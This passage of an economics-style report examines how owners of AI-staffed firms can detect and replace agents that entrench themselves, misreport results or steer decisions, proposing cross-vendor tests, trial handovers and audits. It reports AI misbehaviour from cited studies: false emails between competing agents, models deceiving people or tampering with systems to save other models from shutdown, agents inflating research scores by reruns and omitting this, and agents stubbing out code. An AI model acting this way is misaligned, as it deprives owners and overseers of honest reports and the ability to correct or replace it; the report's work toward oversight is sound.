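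All 100 systems were the same model, so the results are weak evidence about rival developers. A test on opinion polls used nine different language models and real respondents, and weighted mixes of the models again matched people better than the best single model. But all three tests measure average error, whereas ε is the worst error over every action and state. An owner could see a low average error and still face a large ε because of the few decisions where the systems favor the same outcome.

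Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition itself, with at most five or six systems and a handful of states and actions. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the guarantee. Adding a second system often brought a large gain. The ICML 2026 version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the condition fails.

The theory also makes the strong assumption that the user evaluates each system correctly and draws the right conclusions from what it reports. It assumes a fixed rule as well, which does not fit agents that keep changing as they work. An owner is also usually one of many customers. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users and finds that, if each provider must offer everyone the same system, there can be equilibria in which the systems tell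 users nothing useful, even under a similar condition. Tailoring the system to each user removes that problem in the model.

### How alike AI models are

Much of the evidence on similarity concerns mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

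Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Replacing an agent with one from another vendor may therefore make very little difference.

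They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap, but it shows that the choice of model may make little difference to a decision.

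*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also finds that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself, which matters to an owner who asks one AI system to assess another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but its data could not show whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as overly literal reading.

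An owner looking for one sound substitute needs to know how often all the candidates fail at once, and comparing models in pairs cannot show this. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But with the same pairwise figures, all three could also be wrong on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

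Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but its excess over the predicted rate grew as Chen added models to the pool. Chen attributes the excess to problems that every model fails at once, which correlations between pairs do not capture.

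Question format also made a large difference. Chen took 79 science questions that the models had never all failed in multiple-choice form and asked them again without the answer options. All the models then failed the same 10. Most work in an organization is open-ended, so multiple-choice tests probably make substitutes look more independent than they are.

### Shared errors and shared aims

Shared errors don't show that the models have the same goals. Two accountants who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes even if both are honest, and two embezzlers may share only their aim. But shared errors do suggest that different developers' training produces similar results, which makes similar dispositions more plausible. They can also cost the owner money directly, because a replacement that repeats the incumbent's mistakes is no improvement, whatever its motives.

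Evidence about conduct is more useful here. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models running competing vending-machine businesses over a simulated year. The models were told to pursue profit, and their instructions did not mention honesty or deception. An AI judge, backed by checks against the simulation's records, classed 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails between agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations.

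That looks like a common disposition, but the rates differed widely between agents, and about a quarter of the agents' runs contained no misaligned email. A model's business performance did not predict its rate, so an owner cannot find a better-behaved agent just by buying a stronger or weaker one. The odds of a misaligned email were also about 1.6 times as high when stock was low, and they rose by a similar amount after another agent had sent one. The emails went to other businesses, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would treat its owner.

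A model's overall score for good behaviour may be a poor guide to whether it would accept being replaced. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 37 behaviours, finds that models which do well on one tend to do well on the others. Self-preservation is the only behaviour that runs against this pattern. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports experiments in which models deceived people or tampered with systems to save other models from shutdown. Google DeepMind researchers had traced similar findings about self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the goal, but the new study's lead researcher says her team left out such wording.

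### A test across vendors

An owner can compare the current AI agent with other vendors' systems on the firm's own work. The comparison should measure money lost, because accuracy scores do not show how much a failure costs or who benefits from it.

1. Choose candidates that different developers trained separately. A different brand name is not enough.
2. Give every system the same few hundred open-ended tasks, including some in which money is short or another party cheats. The owner must be able to check the results without help from any of the systems or their close relatives.
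3. Write each task in two versions that differ only in who gains from a bad decision. In one version, the decision that is worse for the owner brings AI systems more computing power or a longer contract. In the other, it brings the same benefit to an unrelated supplier. Failures that are equally common in both versions are probably errors, while failures concentrated in the first point to a disposition.
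4. Count the tasks on which the incumbent and all the candidates fail in the same direction. Finding none is only reassuring if there were many tasks. Chen found no joint failures on 130 multiple-choice science questions, which still allows a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Getting that down to 1 percent would take about 370 tasks.

In the running example, replacing the incumbent is better than staying or exiting if the substitute's loss is below 30 and at least 10 below the incumbent's. To check this, the owner should use the high end of the estimate for the substitute and the low end for the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent loses between 22 and 28 and a candidate loses between 5 and 9. Switching leaves at least 81 and staying leaves at most 78, so the candidate passes and the limit on the loss is 19. A candidate that loses between 15 and 20 fails, because switching might leave only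 70 when staying might leave 78.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an agent that recognises the test may behave well until the stakes are higher, as Christiano's influence-seeking systems would. But if every candidate favours AI systems at the owner's expense even in a test, and loses the owner about as much as the incumbent does, the owner should stop counting on replacement and treat 40 as the limit.

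## Pricing the replacement of an entrenched agent

An owner who has found a better agent still has to pay to switch. The cost is 10 in the running example, but it can rise much higher while an agent is in place.

### How managers make themselves expensive to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain how a manager can use shareholders' money to make himself costly to replace. He invests in assets that are worth more under him than under a successor, even when another use of the money would earn the shareholders more. Employees lower down do this too, for instance when a secretary designs a filing system that nobody else can follow.

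One of their examples is a railroad with spare cash, run by the best railroad manager available. He might upgrade the railroad when he ought to pay a dividend, and some invented figures show why. Suppose spending 30 on the upgrade adds 27 to the firm's value under him but only 7 under the best successor, and the board pays him half of his advantage over that successor.

- If he pays the dividend, shareholders receive 30.
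- If he upgrades, his advantage grows by 20, his pay rises by 10, and shareholders keep 17 of the 27.

Shareholders lose 13. The poor investment accounts for 3 of this, and the manager's stronger bargaining position for 10. If he owns 5 percent of the shares, his part of the loss is only 0.65. Once he has spent the money, firing him would be a mistake, because the upgrade is worth 17 to shareholders if he stays and 7 if he leaves.

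Pay in this model includes perquisites and freedom to run the firm as the manager likes. An AI agent would probably gain mostly freedom.

The model also shows how much a manager will invest to entrench himself. A manager who owns a fraction θ of the shares maximizes θ times the firm's value before his pay, plus (1 − θ) times his pay. Suppose that investing I brings in 20√I under him and 80 percent of that under a successor, and that his pay is again half the difference. The firm's value before his pay is 20√I − I, which is highest when he invests 100.

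| Manager's stake | Amount he invests | Firm's value before his pay | His pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Best for the firm) | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 121 | 99 | 22 |
| 20% | 196 | 84 | 28 |
| 10% | 361 | 19 | 38 |

With a 10 percent stake, the manager destroys 81 of value to raise his pay by 18, so agency rent is again a poor measure of the owner's loss.

In this model, the manager holds back only because he owns shares. An AI agent owns no shares, so one that valued its freedom would keep investing as long as somebody funded it. Shleifer and Vishny expect that in practice the board or a hostile bidder would step in once profits fell too low.

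### Hidden information and indispensable knowledge

Managers can also protect themselves by making the firm hard for rivals to assess. Stiglitz and Edlin (1992), in *Discouraging Rivals*, argue that managers' pursuit of rents affects the form of investment as well as the amount. In their account, a manager's pay results from bargaining between the management, the board and rival teams who might take over, so a manager gains by discouraging the rivals.

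Suppose a rival AI vendor thinks taking over a firm's systems is equally likely to cost 10 or 70. It has to quote at least 40 to break even on average. If the true cost is 10, the vendor's uncertainty alone has quadrupled the minimum price of switching.

Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, consider an entrepreneur who borrows to fund a project and can leave at any time. If he leaves, the lender can seize the project's assets but not his skill. By threatening to leave, he can force the lender to accept less than the contract promised. If the remaining returns are R with the entrepreneur and the assets are worth L without him, the lender gets the larger of L and R/2. L may include what a new entrepreneur could earn with the assets, minus his wages, so it corresponds to the owner's best fallback in the running example.

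The R/2 comes from assuming that each side is equally likely to make the decisive offer. Under that assumption, an owner whose only alternative is to sell the assets for 25 would still get 50 of the 100. That is too optimistic when the agent is far more capable than the owner. If the agent held all the bargaining power, the owner would get only 25.

The legal basis of this threat does not apply to AI. *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) traces Hart and Moore's theory to the fact that nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm. A firm can own a copy of an AI model and everything the model has written down. But a firm that rents its agents from a vendor owns no copy, and can lose access even when the vendor wants to keep serving it. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Anthropic's Fable model was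 unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

### The point where replacement stops being the best fallback

In the running example, the owner gets 60 by exiting, so replacing the agent stops being the best fallback once it costs more than 40. If entrenchment raises that cost from 10 to 50, the owner would do better to exit.

Until the switching cost reaches 40 million, each extra million lets the agents lose the owner another million before dismissing them makes sense. An agent that spent 5 million of the firm's money to raise the switching cost from 10 million to 40 million could therefore lose the owner an extra 30 million before dismissal made sense. Raising the switching cost further gains the agent nothing unless exit also gets harder, perhaps because the staff have forgotten how to do the work.

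A flawed substitute lowers the switching cost above which replacement is worse than exit. If the substitute would itself lose the owner 15, that threshold is 25.

Entrenchment can also hinder asset sales. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model division managers who act to make a sale of their own division less likely. AI agents running a division could do this by tying its systems to the rest of the firm.

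### What an owner pays for when switching

The cost of replacing AI agents has at least four sources, and an owner should estimate them separately because they respond to different remedies.

Code is the most familiar example. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes old systems whose behavior can no longer be fully understood from their code, because some of the knowledge is in people's heads and in other teams' expectations. Osmani reports that some engineers now think of agent-written code as inherited code from the day it arrives, since no person made the individual decisions.

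An agent need not intend any of this. According to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, the internet company Cloudflare had agents rebuild a web framework without any human typing, and the resulting code sometimes favors agents' convenience over developers'. A successor agent may have no trouble with such code, but people will find it harder to check the handover.

The second source is the agent's accumulated memory of past decisions, customers and exceptions. Vendors have a reason to make memory easy to import but little reason to make it easy to export. An owner should therefore export it regularly and check that another system can use it.

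Workflows tuned to one model's habits also add to the cost of replacing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having to forbid his agents from running certain commands because the agents kept disrupting each other's work. Another model might need different rules, but Sumner's were written down, which makes them far cheaper to replace than unrecorded habits.

Relations with customers and other agents may be the hardest to transfer. Shleifer and Vishny note that a manager can make informal promises, so that employees and suppliers trust him rather than the firm. They cite the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive left. AI agents could build similar trust with each other, and a successor would start without it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that an agent faces different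 costs and confidence levels when it delegates to an unfamiliar partner than when it delegates to a trusted one.

### How cheap rebuilding has become

There is strong evidence that the code, at least, no longer locks an owner in. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026 he used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand, and says the team would never have done so.

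GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in AI use. Toub (2026), who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The team delivered it in 128 changes and, as InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports, kept releasing new versions throughout.

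*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to think a few engineers with AI can modernize a multi-million-line system in months. The essay responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of one million lines per engineer per month. Sumner's rewrite ran faster than that target, so speed alone is no longer a good objection, at least for code as well tested as Bun's.

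In the running example, where the unit is a million dollars, the AI bill for either project would add less than 0.2 to the switching cost. If replacing the agents costs 50, almost all of that cost must come from something other than generating code. Anthropic, a vendor, similarly argues in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that agents can finish the code in months, but the organization's own process for managing change determines how fast the project moves.

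### Why a cheap rebuild may not free the owner

According to Gergely, a company that wants to repeat Sumner's result needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. An owner with an entrenched agent may have the money but lack the engineer and the tests.

Someone also has to trust the agent that does the rebuilding, or catch its mistakes. When Sumner's agents had to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The reviewers, also copies of Claude, worked well against ordinary bugs but would be less useful against a disposition they shared with the writers. If the incumbent does the rebuilding, it can build in the same dependence on itself.

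The result must also be checkable. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. Still, 19 known faults got through, all of which have since been fixed. In one, a step the program needed ran in the test version but was missing from the version users received.

Passing such tests only shows that the new system does what the old one did. Sumner's port copied at least one mistake from the original. If an incumbent's code quietly sends business to a favoured supplier, a perfect translation will do the same, and tests the incumbent wrote may require it. The owner needs an independent record of what the system should do, such as contracts, bank records or tests that people wrote before the agent arrived.

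It also matters whether people understand the code. Sumner says anyone who understood the old Bun code can understand the new code, because it is a close translation, but that helps only if somebody understood the original. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code, although teammates reviewed the work. If agents wrote the first version, the owner may have no one who can judge its replacement.

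Rebuilding therefore lowers the switching cost most where the work is easy to verify and the original is sound. It lowers the cost much less for work such as negotiation or strategy, where no old output counts as the right answer.

### A timed trial handover

Shleifer and Vishny observe that a board may easily see that the firm has become more dependent on its manager, even when it can't tell whether his investments were good. An owner can measure that dependence directly by handing part of the work to a successor for a fixed period.

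1. Pick a self-contained part of the business at random, such as billing for one region, and give the incumbent no warning. An incumbent that can choose the part, or prepare for the trial, will make the handover look easier than it is.
2. Give a successor from another developer only what the owner already holds: code, records, exported memory and contracts. Allow 30 days. For the first 15, the successor may not ask the incumbent anything.
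3. Let the incumbent keep running the business while the successor works on copies of the same inputs. Move a few willing customers over for real, because copies cannot show whether customers and their agents will accept the change.
4. Have someone other than either agent compare the results. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes a tool that runs old and new code on identical inputs, then plants deliberate defects to see whether the tests catch them. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, recommend keeping the checking systems separate from the coding agent.
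5. Record the days until the successor matches the incumbent, the output it would have lost by then, the cost of setting it up, the questions that only the incumbent could answer, and the customers who refused to move.

Suppose the trial covers a tenth of the business by value. Setting up the successor costs 0.6, and it would have lost 1.9 of output before catching up. If the rest of the business is no harder to hand over, switching everything would cost about 25. With a successor that loses the owner 12, replacement would leave the owner 63, slightly better than exit. If a second trial six months later raises the estimated switching cost to 31, replacement leaves 57 and the owner should rely on exit instead.

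A rise like that is the main warning sign, especially if the business has barely changed. Other signs are exported memory that a rival system cannot use, tests that miss most of the planted defects, and contracts that lapse if the firm changes its agents. Shleifer and Vishny describe a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can complete. An agent that always has a reason to postpone the trial deserves the same suspicion as that manager.

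An owner who sees these signs can limit how much the agent may build before the next trial. Shleifer and Vishny think this is partly why head offices give their divisions tight budgets, since slower investment lets them judge a manager's performance before the manager commits more money. The limit will hold back some good projects, but it is much cheaper to impose while replacing the agent is still worth more than exit.

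## Checking who produces the performance figures

An owner can replace the agents, or do without them, only after noticing that something is wrong. The first sign is usually a performance figure, such as profit, sales or the number of features shipped. The AI agents that do the work often produce these figures, or can at least influence them.

### What rewards do to unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees get a fixed wage when their employer could measure at least part of their output. They answered that incentive pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. A school that pays teachers by test scores will probably get more teaching of basic skills, but less of whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and good writing.

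Suppose the test measures basic skills exactly, and the teacher would teach some of the other skills without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching then reduces to

bonus = B₁ − k·B₂.

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is one half, the best bonus is 6. If k is 1.25, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

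Their example of a home contractor is more extreme. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's care or helpfulness. A job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor is happy to work a set number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for speed makes him put all his effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. A contractor who took some pride in his work could still work carefully if offered a small bonus, so the result depends on the contractor being completely indifferent to how he divides his hours.

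AI agents may not care about wages, but developers train them on scores, and an owner who keeps or drops them according to a dashboard rewards whatever the dashboard measures. A fixed wage has no obvious equivalent for an agent whose training has already rewarded high scores. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies apply more easily to AI agents. An owner can restrict what else an agent may do when its main work is hard to measure, or put easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another. For example, the owner could score one agent on invoices processed and have a different, unscored agent look after customers.

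### Inflated figures that fool nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows why an agent may keep inflating a figure even when everyone knows about the inflation and can subtract it.

In his model, investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, perhaps by neglecting clients or charging prices that drive customers away. Investors can't see him do this. He cares about the current share price because he will sell some of his shares, so he keeps shifting earnings forward until the last dollar costs the firm, next year,

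(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r).

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of his shares the manager sells, and a is the weight investors put on current earnings when they predict future ones. If r and π are 10 percent and a is one half, the manager will give up $1.83 next year to report one more dollar now. At that discount rate, a dollar now is worth only $1.10 next year, so the other 73 cents is wasted.

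An example with invented figures, consistent with the formula, shows why the manager can't easily stop. Underlying earnings average 100 a year. Each year he brings forward 10, which costs the firm 14.7 the next year, so he reports about 95.3. Investors know this and value the firm correctly. If he stopped, he would report 85.3 that year. Investors would still assume he had brought forward 10, so they would conclude that underlying earnings had fallen to 90. They would treat half of that fall as permanent and cut their valuation of the firm by 50. So he carries on, and the firm wastes about 3.3 a year in present value.

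Stein notes that π can also represent the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell. For an AI agent that wants to stay in place, the nearest equivalent is a review that may end in replacement. An owner who reviews agents often and judges them by recent results therefore gives them more reason to inflate those results. Jensen, of Jensen and Meckling, by contrast, thought stock market pressure made managers drop wasteful projects. Stein accepts that it can, but doubts that outsiders who know less than the manager can make him drop only the bad ones.

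Ordinary accounts are a poor way to detect managers who cut investment to raise earnings, because managers are least likely to cut the investments that accounts record well, such as factories. The cuts may still carry some information. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) presents a model in which managers who know that a setback is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and so signal that the firm is sound, though the strongest firms don't need to do this.

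The investors in Stein's model can correctly discount inflated figures because they know what the manager wants and what he loses by inflating them. An owner who knew as much about an AI agent would have some protection, because the agent could influence that owner only to a limited extent. But the owner may not know either of these things about a new agent.

### Noisy, gamed and self-written figures

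A test score is noisy if some pupils guess luckily. A teacher can game it by drilling likely questions or by cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. If a teacher marks the papers herself and nobody else sees them, she can report any score she likes.

Noise is the mildest problem because it averages out over enough independent measurements. Gaming doesn't average out, but it can often move a figure only so far. When an agent writes its own performance figure, the error is limited only by what the reader will believe.

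In the running example, replacement is worth 90, so an owner who accepts reports without checking them keeps the agents as long as they report at least 90.

| Kind of figure | Lowest true value that can appear as 90 | Most the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, but accurate to within 2 | 88 | 12 |
| Gameable by up to 15 | 75 | 25 |
| Written by the agents | 0 | 100 |

An owner who knows that the agents can add 15 to their results might insist on a report of 105. Even faithful agents, who really deliver 100, would then have to inflate their figures to keep the job, which is the same problem Stein describes.

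The loss from a false report grows over time. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm worth 100 earns 10 a year. Suppose the agents bring in 4 a year but report 9.5, and that replacing them with faithful agents would cost 10 no matter when the owner found out.

- An owner who found out immediately would lose 10.
- Finding out after one year would raise the loss to about 15 in present value.
- After five years it would be 29, and after ten years 41.

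An outside check that costs 0.2 a year has a total cost of 2 in present value. If the agents are misreporting on this scale and the check brings discovery forward from year five to year one, it saves about 14. The check is therefore worth buying if the owner thinks the chance of such misreporting is more than about one in seven.

### Coding activity and finished software

Software is a good place to see how far a performance figure can differ from what the owner wants, because developers leave records at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

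Measures closer to the act of typing rose more. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, lines of code reached 17.3 times their previous level, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 percent, and releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use, measured by ratings or downloads, during the apps' first three months.

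They attribute the gap to the people who still have to review and release the code. This explanation doesn't require anyone to cheat, but an owner who paid by the line would still have greatly overestimated the gain. Low use is an imperfect measure of value, since good new apps may take time to find users. The study also omits most software that companies write for themselves, and an AI-staffed organization would probably write a lot of it.

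He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, and the study's main estimate of AI's own effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

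A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked for this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gains began when each developer started using AI and changed little at the date of the announcement. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. These results are good evidence against gaming and against a sudden collapse in quality, but as He and colleagues say, they do not show what the extra code was worth.

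The reversal rate also became less independent of the AI tools during the study. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By then, AI tools were writing about 90 percent of the pull requests. Developers reverse a change only after a person or a tool notices a fault, so a low reversal rate became weaker evidence of sound code as human review declined.

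*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds less human review in open-source AI projects too, mainly where automation is heaviest. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30 percent of those from operators of agent fleets. Even before agentic tools arrived, people reviewed only about 50 percent of these operators' pull requests. The review rate for AI-written code in general was about 8 percentage points lower than for code with no sign of AI, and this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

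### Agents that report on their own research

The clearest evidence on self-written reports comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. The researchers then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

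Both models struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. The technique works on any noisy measure. If someone tries a useless method ten times and reports only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Owen and Bye can't tell whether the cause was deliberate cheating or confusion, but an owner would have the same problem either way.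 The write-ups mostly misled by omission, so checking each sentence for truth would not have been enough. Owen and Bye found the problem because they had the transcripts and a known result for comparison.

Developers' own safety reports, known as system cards, can have a similar weakness. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, short of time, it had used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The essay criticizes the company for then largely dismissing this risk because it had found no evidence of danger. That criticism seems fair to the extent that the reassuring evidence came through the same software. The disclosure does not show that the model biased any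 test, and a bug fix leaves a record that someone else can inspect. But an owner who relies on a system card to judge an agent's disposition should know whether anyone has inspected that record.

### Evidence that bypasses the agents

A useful way to judge any remedy is to ask whether the information reaches the owner without passing through the agents.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the agents can still distort |
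|---|---|---|
| A balance that comes straight from the bank | How much cash the firm had that day | Timing, by delaying bills, borrowing or cutting investment |
| Customer payments | Somebody paid | The sale, by promising a refund or secretly funding the buyer |
| A physical count by people | The goods exist | Who owns the goods and what they are worth |
| A machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement covers what the owner cares about |

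Bank records are an important check on reported profits. Agents that report 9.5 a year but bring in 4 have to explain why 5.5 is missing from the account. Their best excuse is probably that they invested it in something hard to value, such as software or customer goodwill. The bank statement can't show whether that's true, but it narrows a vague worry about profits to the question of what one asset is worth.

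Proofs are stronger evidence but apply to far fewer questions. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the author's motives don't matter. An owner might get a proof that a payment system never pays the same invoice twice. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means this, and that the firm runs the system the proof describes.

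### Outside auditors

An auditor's independence depends on the terms of the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the terms of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It took no payment, had 10 business days of access to test the model's capabilities, and used five tasks to do so. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation concerned the model's effect on AI research and did not assess its alignment. An owner who heard only that an outsider had evaluated the model might assume that the evaluation covered much more than it did.

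Outsiders may also have to rely on the developer's numbers. METR (2026) did not consider any of its own estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (roughly, how long a task the model can handle) to be robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was unlikely to be far ahead of its rivals.

Evaluations like these could help an owner choose a model, but they won't show whether an AI-staffed firm's sales last quarter were real. The owner needs an auditor of the firm itself to check that.

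That auditor will probably use AI too, possibly the same model as the agents. If so, it may share the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about that model's safety assessment, because the AI evaluators came largely from its own family. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. They also expect the temptation to do this to grow, because the cost of producing work is falling much faster than that of having people check it.

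An audit that relies on the same model can still be worth having. A bank's confirmation of a balance is the same whichever model reads it, and so is a warehouse count. But the owner can no longer trust the auditor's judgment about which records to examine, which explanations to accept and what an unusual asset is worth. People can cheaply take over the choice of records by drawing the sample at random. Judging explanations and valuing unusual assets requires someone with independent knowledge, which is expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects without help, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both papers. Few owners will have such well-informed judges for everything their agents do.

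### Tracing a figure to its source

The owner, or a person who reports only to the owner, can do most of the following without understanding how the agents work.

1. List the few figures that would change the decision to keep the agents. Note who chose each measure, because an agent that picks its own measure can pick a flattering one.
2. For each figure, find the first record of the underlying event, such as an order or a delivery, and follow it through every system up to the report. Mark the earliest point at which an agent could write or change it.
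3. Get the same fact from an outsider who would lose money if it were wrong. Use a route the agents don't control, such as the owner's own bank login. A dashboard that the agents built does not count.
4. Check all the largest entries and a random sample of the rest. If 5 percent of entries are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent are false, it takes about 300.
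5. Work backwards as well, from outside records to the report. Start with complaints, supplier invoices, bank withdrawals and logs of failed attempts, and see which of them the report leaves out. This is how an owner would catch omissions like those in the AI agents' research write-ups.
6. Include some tasks whose answers the owner already knows, and compare the agents' accounts of them with what happened.
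7. Recalculate the value of the firm using only the figures that have outside support.

Suppose the agents report that the firm is worth 95 under them. Customer contracts and payments support 62 of that, and goods that people have counted and priced support another 13. The remaining 20 is the agents' own estimate of what their new software will earn. Replacing the agents is worth 90, so keeping them makes sense only if the software is worth at least 15. The owner can ask an independent valuer whether it is, and should plan to replace the agents if the valuer can't support that figure.

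## Calculating how far an agent can steer a rational owner

Even if every figure that reaches the owner is true, the agents may choose which tests to run and which questions to investigate. Economists have shown that when an owner knows this and allows for it, the agents can still change many of the owner's decisions, but they cannot leave the owner worse off, on average, than if the owner had ignored them.

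### A test designed to win approval

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). Its example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to an AI agent that wants its owner to approve projects.

Suppose 30 percent of projects are good, so the owner's prior belief that any given project is good is 30 percent. Approving a bad project is as bad for the owner as rejecting a good one, so the owner approves when the chance that a project is good is at least 50 percent. The agent wants approval whether or not the project is good. It chooses a test (a signal, in Kamenica and Gentzkow's terms) and must report the result honestly. The owner knows how the test works.

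The agent's best test passes every good project and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Out of 100 projects, 30 are good and 70 are bad, so 30 of each pass. A project that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being good, which is just enough for the owner to approve it.

| Test | Projects approved (of 100) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The agent's best test | 60 | 70 |
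| A perfect test | 30 | 100 |

The owner approves 60 projects, knowing that only 30 of them are good and that the agent designed the test to win approvals. Each approval is still reasonable, but the owner is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if the agent had said nothing. The test identifies 40 projects as certainly bad, but the owner would have rejected those anyway.

### Finding the agent's best test

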